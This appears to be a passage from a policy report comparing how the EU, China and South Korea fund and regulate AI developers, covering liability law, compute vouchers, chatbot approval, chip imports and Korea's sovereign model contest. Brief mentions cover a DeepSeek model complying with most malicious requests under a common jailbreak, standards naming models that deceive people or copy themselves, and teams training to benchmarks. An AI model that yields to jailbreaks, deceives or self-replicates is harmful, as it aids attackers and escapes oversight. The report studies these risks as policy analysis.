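The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE, mentions new restrictions on AI-generated child abuse material and intimate deepfakes made without consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

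The delay had a practical justification. European standards bodies were supposed to finish the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a second one in August. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Without the others, a company could spend money on compliance and later find that its work did not meet the standards.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If that is right, companies will face the same expensive duties in December 2027 and have a strong reason to ask for another delay.

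The EU probably postponed the duties that matter less for safety. The high-risk duties fall mostly on companies that turn a model into a product for a particular use. Laufer and colleagues found that a weak rule for those companies alone can lead the model's developer to do less safety work. The Omnibus leaves Europe with the opposite arrangement for 16 months, in which developers of general-purpose models have duties and many of their business customers do not.

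### Liability after 9 December

A victim of a faulty AI product will soon find it easier to sue. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or its link to the harm when the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove.

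The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or businesses' own claims, so a company that loses money in an AI-assisted hack cannot use it. A laboratory can be liable when another company builds its model into a defective product. If a hacker contributed to the harm, that doesn't reduce the laboratory's liability to the victim.

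In Tsoy's model, liability can discourage safety investment when it covers accidents that nobody could have prevented. The directive partly avoids this problem by letting a company argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may limit that defence. A laboratory that tests its models thoroughly will find more defects, and a court may later ask why it released the model anyway. Testing less would give it little protection, however, because the defence depends on what anyone could have known.

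Courts must also presume a defect when a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help a victim win a lawsuit. The Omnibus weakens this effect for high-risk systems, because fewer AI Act duties will apply to them until December 2027.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal for a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped victims who sue over a company's carelessness, including in cases such as discrimination that product liability does not cover. These victims still have to rely on 27 different sets of national rules. Von der Leyen launched InvestAI on the same day as the announcement. The timing fits a general turn towards competitiveness, but it does not show that one decision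 caused the other.

### Who signed and who refused

Most leading Western laboratories signed the code of practice in summer 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must find its own way to show that it meets them.

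Meta refused to sign the code, which its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had already excluded European users from the licence for some of its open models, so it was more willing than its rivals to keep products out of Europe. It may also have had less to lose, because it earned most of its money from advertising.

xAI signed only the safety chapter and described the copyright provisions as overreach. If safety work had been the most expensive part of the code, one would expect a reluctant company to reject that chapter first. xAI may have considered the safety chapter cheap because it was already planning similar work, or because it expected to set undemanding limits for itself.

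In a letter on 3 July 2025, more than 40 European executives asked the EU for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They included the heads of Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which had gathered the €150 billion in private pledges, published the letter. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day, but four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems.

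### Mistral's double position

Mistral has had public support from the beginning. When it released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, an EU-funded supercomputer in Italy, for their resources. France's public investment bank is a shareholder, and the French armed forces have signed an agreement to use its models.

Mistral also lobbied the French government for lighter rules. In November 2023, while lawmakers were finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for the most general models. The final Act kept the binding duties but eased them for open models below the systemic-risk threshold, which suited Mistral's open-model strategy.

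In July 2025, Mistral asked for a two-year pause and also became one of the first companies to say it would sign the code. It had reasons to do both. A delay would have saved it some work, and once the Commission refused, signing was the simplest way to show compliance. Looking trustworthy also helps a European company that wants to sell to governments and banks.

The Commission would find it difficult to punish Mistral. Outside estimates put its 2024 model Mistral Large 2 above the systemic-risk threshold, so the strictest duties probably apply to some of its work. But a large fine would weaken the developer that European governments most want to succeed. If the Commission were lenient with Mistral, American laboratories could reasonably demand the same treatment. The gigafactories worsen this conflict because they need European customers that train large models.

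### What compliance costs

The available compliance cost figures mostly concern high-risk systems. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. Within that range is an estimate of about €29,000 from a 2021 study that the Commission paid for. The Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies calculated how long each required task would take and multiplied the hours by typical wages. They assumed a system that cost €170,000 to develop, so compliance added about 17% to the development cost.

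The Center for Data Innovation, part of the business-friendly think tank ITIF, used this work to claim that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. Their objection is convincing, because many companies test and document their software even when no law requires it. But the original estimate was based on assumed working hours rather than companies' accounts, and the Commission had an interest in a low number.

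Neither estimate is very informative about frontier models. As a rough illustration, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost €14 million at €2 an hour. Hiring ten people at €200,000 each to handle the systemic-risk duties would add €2 million a year, or 14% of the cost of the run. For a run 100 times larger, the same team would add only 0.14%. A leading laboratory would need more people, but probably not 100 times more. The duties are therefore a greater burden on a developer just above the threshold than on OpenAI or Google, even though the code allows smaller companies to comply in simpler ways.

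### Help with compliance, or a lesson in waiting?

Supporters of the European approach can argue that public money helps smaller companies afford to comply with the rules. A start-up that receives 50,000 free chip-hours at an AI factory saves about €100,000 at the same assumed price, which is more than the estimated cost of compliance for two high-risk systems. The saving frees up money for safety work only if the company would otherwise have bought the compute.

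Some public support is meant to help companies comply. In a call for proposals, EuroHPC JU (2026) asks AI factories to coordinate their work and promote trustworthiness, among other goals. Shared advice could help small companies, which need similar documents and make similar mistakes. The argument is weak for frontier developers such as Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 and could pay for a compliance team itself.

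Critics can reply that the EU has taught companies to lobby and wait. Suppose a company has 20 high-risk systems and expects to spend €30,000 on compliance for each. If its money earns 8% a year, postponing that €600,000 for 16 months saves it about €64,000, which is a small reward for lobbying. If the delay ends in weaker duties, the company could gain much more, because it might avoid a large part of the €600,000 altogether. Companies that prepared early could have spent that same amount unnecessarily.

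The critics' reading fits the high-risk rules fairly well, although the missing standards would have created pressure for a delay even without the executives' letter. It fits the frontier rules poorly, because the executives asked for a pause there too and did not get one. A laboratory that had ignored its duties in the hope of a delay would have risked fines since August 2026. In Europe, the duties most relevant to frontier safety have also been the most predictable. This gives laboratories a better reason to build a permanent safety team than the American export controls did, but the reason will weaken if the Commission never uses its powers.

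## China: compute subsidies, model approval and limits on foreign chips

A Chinese developer needs approval from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before it offers a chatbot to the public, whereas a European developer can release a model first and answer to the Commission afterwards. Chinese cities pay part of the computing bills of companies that build or use AI models. The central government wants those companies to catch up with American laboratories, but it also wants them to buy Chinese chips, so it has kept out most of the Nvidia chips that the US government has approved for sale to them.

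### Chip funds, cheap power and vouchers

The largest national programmes support chipmaking. In May 2024 the finance ministry, state banks and other investors put 344 billion yuan (then about $48 billion) into the third phase of China's main chip fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. The government has also offered subsidies to firms and institutes that could make progress on 22 computing technologies by 2026, according to an announcement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

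The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that run on Chinese chips. Those chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so part of the discount only offsets the extra electricity they need.

Many cities also give developers compute vouchers to help them rent computing power. Shenzhen's vouchers cover up to half of the rent, or 60% for start-ups, with a limit of 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) per recipient, according to the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's redemption guide, *深圳市科技创新局2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026). In 2024 the bureau set the annual limit at 3 million yuan for smaller firms and 2 million for larger ones. Companies, universities and research institutes can apply, but the bureau's 2025 application guide requires them to spend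 at least 500,000 yuan a year on renting compute.

Other local governments are more generous. Yicai Global (2026) reported that Shanghai would pay up to 40 million yuan to companies that rent computing power for industrial AI. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* reported that local governments may cover up to 80% of a small firm's rental fees.

These sums are useful to a start-up but trivial for the largest developers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to an unnamed source in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). That is 3,000 times Shenzhen's limit. A start-up gets help with only about the first 20 million yuan of its computing bill. At an assumed 14 yuan an hour, that amount would rent an Nvidia H100 for about 1.4 million hours, a fifth of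 the hours needed to train a model past the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

Safety plays almost no part in who gets a compute voucher. The bureau's 2026 application checklist has seven items, such as a valid rental contract and no double funding, and none concerns what the model can do. The redemption guide also requires applicants whose work raises questions of science ethics or safety to comply with national law, but that law already applied to them.

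### How a chatbot gets approved

China's interim rules on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services available to the public in mainland China. A developer first tests its own model against a technical standard, which a national committee published in 2024 and revised as a national standard in 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The first group includes inciting subversion and damaging the country's image, but also promoting terrorism.

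The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. In sampled tests, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of permitted ones. The limit on refusing permitted questions is sensible because it gives developers a reason to avoid overblocking. American officials gave laboratories no such reason when they imposed the June export controls.

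The developer then sends its results to the provincial office of the CAC, which passes them to the national office. Officials also question the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that many of their questions concerned politically sensitive subjects. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation and that the process took months. The law calls this step a filing, but it works much like a licence because officials can hold up a launch.

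The CAC publishes a list of services that pass. The list had 302 entries at the end of 2024 and has grown a lot since. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model can use a simpler local procedure.

Providers also have duties after launch. Since September 2025, they have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for these labels when users upload content.

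An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 added the first mention of AI to China's Cybersecurity Law. The new article commits the state to supporting algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, and to better ethical rules and stronger risk monitoring. The government is therefore committed to both funding and restricting AI, but the article sets no test or capability threshold for models.

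| Measure | Duties about content | Duties about dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and security assessment | Detailed tests, with minimum pass rates | No specific test for help with hacking or weapons |
| Labelling rules | Visible and hidden labels | None |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law | None specific to AI | General promise of risk monitoring |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Voluntary advice | Voluntary advice on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |

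Chinese officials are aware of the more extreme dangers. The 2024 standard mentioned models that deceive people or copy themselves, as well as malware and biological weapons, but it set no pass rate for any of them. A developer can therefore get a chatbot approved without showing that it is unable, or even unwilling, to help with a serious attack.

### Chips that Washington approved and Beijing held back

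China's limits on Nvidia chips are much harder to determine than its content rules because the government has published very little about them. The CAC is on record as having summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. That November, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres.

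Almost everything reported about Beijing's treatment of the more powerful H200 also comes from unnamed people. In January 2026, officials told customs agents to stop H200 imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*. Two weeks later, TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could buy more than 400,000 of the chips. But a source quoted by The Decoder said the terms of the approvals were so restrictive that buyers were not placing orders. The same article said officials had discussed making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips first. Quartz (2026) reported that sales had frozen by May, after Beijing gave buyers new directions.

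Officials partly relented in July, telling companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model). Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief and thought self-sufficiency remained the aim. Treating training and inference differently makes some sense, because Nvidia's advantage matters most in training.

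By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is 20 times the number that could reach California's frontier threshold in three months. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, enough to pass the EU's lower threshold in about four weeks. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relayed a Financial Times report that regulators let companies use the remaining chips in Hong Kong, outside the mainland's customs border. Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report.

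The best on-the-record evidence comes from Nvidia. On the company's 17 November earnings call, Colette Kress said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. As of early December, Beijing seems to allow small imports for training and refuse large ones, but it has not published a rule that developers could use to plan.

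The policy is defensible because the United States has repeatedly changed what it will sell, and a Chinese laboratory that relies on Nvidia could lose its supply within weeks. Large and steady orders also give Chinese chipmakers the money to improve. But these chipmakers cannot make enough chips for their existing customers, which has undermined the policy. Their main domestic manufacturer, SMIC, has had trouble expanding, and tighter American rules have limited their use of factories abroad.

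The shortage also makes the vouchers less effective. Charlie Chai, an analyst quoted in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*, said the vouchers would help with cost but not with scarcity. If the supply of chips cannot grow, a subsidy lets customers bid more for the same chips, and much of the benefit goes to whoever owns them. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. If rental prices also tripled, a customer with a 50% voucher would still pay one and a half times the old price.

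### Chinese chips, foreign data centres and open weights

Chinese developers have tried to get compute from several sources, and many rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia until the American rule of November 2026 restricted this. Moonshot warned that losing access could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Z.AI, another leading start-up, fell behind schedule on its next flagship model. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

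Large companies are now shifting money to Chinese suppliers. Tencent might move as much as half of its budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals, according to two unnamed sources in AsiaOne's report of 2 December. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the three has decided how much to move. Pressure at home also contributed. Liu (2026) reported in July, in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*, that Beijing was directly pressing AI companies to use more local chips.

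The same companies are still ordering from Nvidia. According to Reuters, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. They seem to be hedging because they don't trust either government to keep its policy.

AI models can be trained on Chinese chips. In January 2026 Z.AI released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. Training a frontier language model takes far more computing power, and executives and analysts quoted by Reuters expect that a wider move to Chinese chips would slow development.

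Most leading Chinese developers also release open weights, so anyone can download and run their models. This suits a company short of chips, because foreign customers can run the models on their own hardware. Chip limits are probably not the main reason, though, since Alibaba was releasing open models in 2023, when the shortage was less severe.

The CAC's approval rules have little effect on these downloads. They cover services for the mainland public, so a developer can publish weights for foreign users without passing the content tests. It can also meet part of the standard by adding filters to its own chatbot, and those filters don't come with the downloaded model.

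### What outside tests found

China's vouchers would probably be a good test of the prediction that unconditional compute subsidies mostly increase capability if Chinese laboratories published figures on safety staff and safety compute. They publish hardly any, so outsiders have to judge their safety practice from the models and documents they release.

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers on safety. Z.AI and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D−, while Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+. Meta and xAI also got a D, so the Chinese companies were close to the weaker American ones. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish and may miss work that Chinese developers report only to regulators.

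CAISI, the American government's testing unit, examined DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In tests of political bias, DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. Chinese developers had apparently been more successful at shaping political answers than at blocking misuse.

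CAISI had an obvious stake in this result, and it tested downloaded weights instead of DeepSeek's own service, which has extra filters. The models are also more than a year old. Still, a hacker would choose the downloaded version, and the gap in compliance is too large for the testers' bias alone to explain.

DeepSeek published more about the safety of its R1 model after peer reviewers asked for more information. Its January 2025 paper on R1 had very little on safety, but the peer-reviewed version published in the journal Nature that September included a detailed safety evaluation with jailbreak tests. No Chinese regulator seems to have required DeepSeek to publish the results.

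Some Chinese work on dangerous capabilities goes much further than the approval rules require. In July 2025 the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI and tested Chinese and foreign models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological misuse and self-replication. This research doesn't show that commercial developers spend much on the same problems. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed safety commitments in December 2024, but these were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them.

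### Does approval pay for safety or for content control?

The approval rules have probably increased spending on content control a great deal and on other safety work only a little. A company that fails the content tests cannot legally offer its chatbot to the Chinese public, so most of its domestic consumer revenue can depend on passing them. Spending another million yuan to find out whether the model can help design a pathogen does not improve its chances of approval.

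Shenzhen's model vouchers strengthen this incentive by covering up to 30% of a customer's cost of using a model, normally with a limit of 1 million yuan a year. According to the Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, the model must be registered with the CAC. A customer that spends 3 million yuan on a registered model can recover 900,000 yuan, so an unregistered competitor would have to charge 30% less to match the price. This conditional funding rewards a safety procedure, but one that mostly measures content.

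Some of the work needed to pass model approval is also useful for preventing misuse. A developer needs people who can filter training data, write hostile questions and train a model to refuse, and the same people could train it to refuse hacking requests. A laboratory that has never needed such a team would have to build one. CAISI's results suggest that by the middle of 2025 DeepSeek had not applied much of this work to preventing misuse, at least in the weights it published.

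The government could change this without a new law or agency by adding tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons to the existing standard. The CAC could then refuse to register models that failed. This would give developers a strong commercial reason to work on these risks, and Shenzhen's vouchers would automatically reward that work. Open weights would be the larger difficulty, and the approval rules would have to cover them too.

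### One plan, many governments

The best argument that China's incentives are more coherent than America's is that the central government can make such a change itself. No court has struck down the CAC's approval system, and no province can opt out of it. *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, describes national plans that set the direction while provinces and cities add their own incentives. The policies on domestic chips work well together. The chip fund supplies capital, the power discounts lower running costs, and the import limits steer customers towards Chinese suppliers.

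Local governments often compete with one another for AI companies, according to a translator's note in CSET's *Certain Measures of the Qianhai Shenzhen-Hong Kong Modern Service Industry Cooperation Zone*. Qingdao drew on Beijing's and Shenzhen's policies for its own subsidies, according to China Daily's *Qingdao unveils robust support policies for AI industry* (2025). Beijing E-Town (2026), a development zone in the capital, advertises model vouchers worth up to 65%, more than twice Shenzhen's rate. A city that added a safety condition on its own might lose start-ups to its neighbours, which is a good reason for the central government to set one.

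Cities also differ on whose chips to subsidise. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips* reported that a 2024 draft policy offered subsidies to companies in the capital that bought Chinese-made chips. None of the seven items on Shenzhen's checklist concerns where the chips come from, although the city might screen computing suppliers separately. A Shenzhen start-up could therefore get public money to rent Nvidia chips while the central government was trying to reduce the industry's reliance on them.

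Some Chinese state institutions still buy American chips. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes procurement records showing that a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October. The central government may have approved the purchase, so it doesn't prove that the university defied anyone. But Chinese policy on the H200 had changed direction at least three times between January and July, and another developer could not have worked out from any published rule whether it would be allowed to buy the chips too.

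## South Korea: choosing national AI developers and regulating them

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT both funds and regulates the country's leading AI developers. It chooses a few companies to build national AI models and pays for their compute. It also enforces the AI Basic Act, a general AI law that has applied to the same companies since 22 January 2026. Unlike most governments that subsidise AI, South Korea has published detailed scores for the companies competing for support, so outsiders can see how much safety counted.

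### Five teams, then three

The ministry launched its sovereign foundation model project in June 2025 to build models in Korea that reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. In August it chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to share 200 billion won (about $150 million) in support, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025).

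Each team received 2.8 billion won for data, as well as access to shared datasets (Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*). *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reports that the ministry also offered about 500 of Nvidia's B200 chips in late 2025, 768 in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second half. The latest allotment is worth 40 billion won to each team, far more than the data funding.

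Some of the money went to the recipients' competitors. According to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*, the ministry hired SK Telecom and Naver Cloud to lease chips to the project, so neither company received free chips at first. SK Telecom had to find its own compute for the first two rounds.

The ministry planned to drop one team in the first round, but in January 2026 it dropped two. NC AI's scores were too low. Naver Cloud was among the top four, but DigitalToday reported that its model failed the test of domestic origin. A team may use open-source designs, but it has to train the model from scratch. Naver had used a ready-made encoder from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. The ministry then invited applications for a replacement. Naver did not reapply, and the start-up Motif Technologies won the place.

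Motif lost its place in the sovereign model project in August, after the second round. SK Telecom, Upstage and LG are now in the third round, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

### How much safety counted

In the first round, the ministry and the AI Safety Institute, a state testing body, tested safety and reliability. These tests were part of a benchmark worth 10 points out of 100, which also covered mathematics, knowledge and long texts. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) gives the full second-round results.

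| Part of the score | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| National Information Society Agency (NIA) benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Outside experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Professional users | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Members of the public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
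| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Two of the NIA benchmark's eight areas were safety and "social safety". If every area counted equally, these two were worth 3.75 points out of 100. The real figure may differ. Upstage had a higher raw total than SK Telecom on this benchmark but got fewer points for it, which suggests that some areas counted more than others.

Better safety results could not have saved Motif, which finished 3.2 points behind LG. Even a perfect score on the whole NIA benchmark would have added only 2.3 points.

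*독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* (서, 2026) lists the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index, which cover skills such as office work, coding and scientific reasoning. One checks whether a model makes up facts, but none checks whether it would help with a cyberattack. The four teams averaged 38% of the available points on this index and 87% on the NIA benchmark. A team seeking extra points would therefore have had many more to gain from coding than from safety.

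The experts could also reward safety when they graded each team's strategy, results and wider impact. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that LG won praise for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI, but nobody has published how many points LG received for this.

Teams had to meet the domestic-origin requirement regardless of their score. Naver had enough points to stay in the project but lost its place because it didn't meet that requirement, whereas a team with a poor safety result would have lost a few points at most. The ministry could also have made a minimum safety result a requirement.

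Motif came last even though it led the Artificial Analysis index by ten raw points, because the experts and both groups of users rated it lowest. The scoring favoured capable models that people found useful, and safety was a small part of it.

### The AI Basic Act

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-performance" AI, which the ministry defines as systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's and ten times the European one. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of such systems may have to plan for risks and protect users throughout the system's life.

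"High-impact" AI means systems whose mistakes could seriously harm people, for example in healthcare, hiring or lending. Companies that provide it must have human oversight, a plan to protect users, and records of their safety measures. They must also try to assess its effects on fundamental rights. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that a powerful model used in a hospital could fall under both sets of duties. Companies offering generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and disclose realistic synthetic content.

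The penalties are small. According to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*, the ministry will usually order a company to correct a violation first, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $22,000) if the violation continues.

Even these fines are mostly on hold. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year in its announcement of the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. Investigations are generally on hold too, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US Commerce Department's trade website. Officials may extend the grace period (Asia News Network, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). South Korea brought all of its duties into force and postponed the penalties for nearly all violations, whereas the European Union delayed some of the duties.

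### No funded model seems to cross the threshold

The published size of one model and the number of chips on offer suggest that the high-performance duties don't yet apply to any funded model. SK Telecom (2025) says its first entry, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The model's full name indicates that it uses about 33 billion of them at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text, so A.X K1 would have needed about 500 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. For comparison, Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models.

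The public chips alone could not have brought a team to the threshold either. A thousand B200s running continuously for six months, at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. If a team had spent its allotments from all three rounds on a single model, it would have reached about 3.2 × 10^25, or a third of the threshold. To reach the threshold, a company would have to add about twice that much compute from its own chips.

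This could change in 2027. The government plans to start a separate frontier programme that March, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of equity investment. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of this is for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Even if each chip were no faster than a B200, together they could reach the threshold in about four months.

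The government would then own part of a developer that it also regulates. The grace period could end as early as January 2027, so the first Korean companies with duties for high-performance AI might face penalties from the start. If the ministry extends the grace period, a company could use public money to build a frontier model before anyone can be fined for neglecting the model's safety.

The government says it needs the second programme because the leading models have improved quickly. Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, about three quarters of the best Claude model's 63 and well short of the 95% goal.

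### What the companies did

The companies argued mostly about the scoring. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif filed an objection and demanded the detailed scores, which the ministry then released. Motif also suspected that users had favoured famous brands. That is plausible if the users knew who made each model, but it doesn't explain why the experts also ranked Motif last.

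According to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*, people at two of the three remaining teams wanted the third round to rely less on fixed proportions or on benchmarks, because a company can train a model to do well on a particular test. The ministry agrees the criteria with the teams before each round, so the teams could also ask for safety to count for more, but there is no public sign that any of them has.

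Before the second round, the teams concentrated on showing that their models were useful. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차전 앞두고 막판 분주…'산업 활용성'에 총력*, describes research presentations and product demonstrations, which suited a contest that awarded 40 points for users and wider impact.

Elimination did not cut Naver Cloud off from public support. It is one of three companies hosting 13,000 chips that the government is buying for about 1.46 trillion won, according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). In September its consortium also beat SK Telecom and Upstage to a government contract to build a cybersecurity model, as reported in The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). Elimination is therefore a weaker threat to a large company than to a start-up like Motif.

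Several of the clearest safety publications came from organisations outside the three remaining teams:

- Kakao let the government test its Kanana model, and the ministry published the results in December 2025. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) notes that Kanana beat models from Meta and Mistral, but both of those were more than a year old.
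- KT and Korea University released a safety benchmark with 14,135 test samples in June 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*.
- ETRI, a public research institute that belonged to NC AI's eliminated team, released an image-reading model with built-in safety features and a benchmark to go with it.

Kakao and KT had both applied to the project in 2025 without success, so the prospect of further rounds can't explain their later work. The experts' praise for LG suggests that it does some safety work, so the funded teams don't necessarily neglect safety. The companies' known publications are too few to show what the project or the Act changed.

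Requests to delay the Act came mainly from start-ups and legislators. In April 2025 the lawmaker Hwang Jung-a proposed delaying its regulatory duties by three years. In a survey by the industry group Startup Alliance late that year, about 98% of 101 AI start-ups said they had no proper system for complying. None of the five original teams seems to have campaigned publicly for a delay under its own name. They had little reason to, because the fines were so low and a grace period had already been promised.

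### Does a light start favour capability work?

For now, the incentives favour capability over safety. A place in the third round is worth 40 billion won in chips, more than 1,300 times the maximum fine. The teams compete every six months under criteria that the ministry calls a "moving target". A safety project that takes two years to produce results would do little to help a team that could be eliminated by February.

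Postponing the fines probably matters less than the scoring. Even a guaranteed fine of 30 million won would be negligible for SK Telecom or LG, and the high-performance duties don't apply to their models. Ending the grace period would hardly change the teams' reasons to work on capability.

The government argues that companies need time and help to learn how to comply. The ministry runs a help desk and has published guidelines, and The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* mentions consulting and financial support. This argument is good when applied to small companies. A start-up unsure whether its hiring software counts as high-impact can ask officials without worrying that the question will lead to a fine. The Startup Alliance survey suggests that many start-ups needed this kind of help.

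Critics think the government wanted to avoid regulating at all. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The wording supports the critics, but a moratorium can be useful if companies use it to prepare.

Preparation for frontier duties has been slow. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models by August, all after release. South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for inspecting a model before release. Developers therefore get no practice giving officials early access or fixing the problems officials then find.

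The funding project could provide that practice without a new law. The teams already submit models to the ministry for scoring, and could agree not to release them until the AI Safety Institute has tested them. The ministry is still considering what to add to the third-round criteria, so it could also require a minimum level of safety, as it does for domestic origin. A team that stood to lose 40 billion won in chips would take that requirement much more seriously than the fine.

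The same condition would be more valuable in the frontier programme, where the models will be more powerful and the public investment much larger. The terms announced by early October covered chips, training data and matching private investment. The ministry had not yet published the criteria for applicants.

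## What is known about spending on safety

No frontier laboratory seems to publish its full spending on safety. The companies occasionally release figures, but these usually cover one project or one week, and the companies define each figure differently.

### Figures from the laboratories

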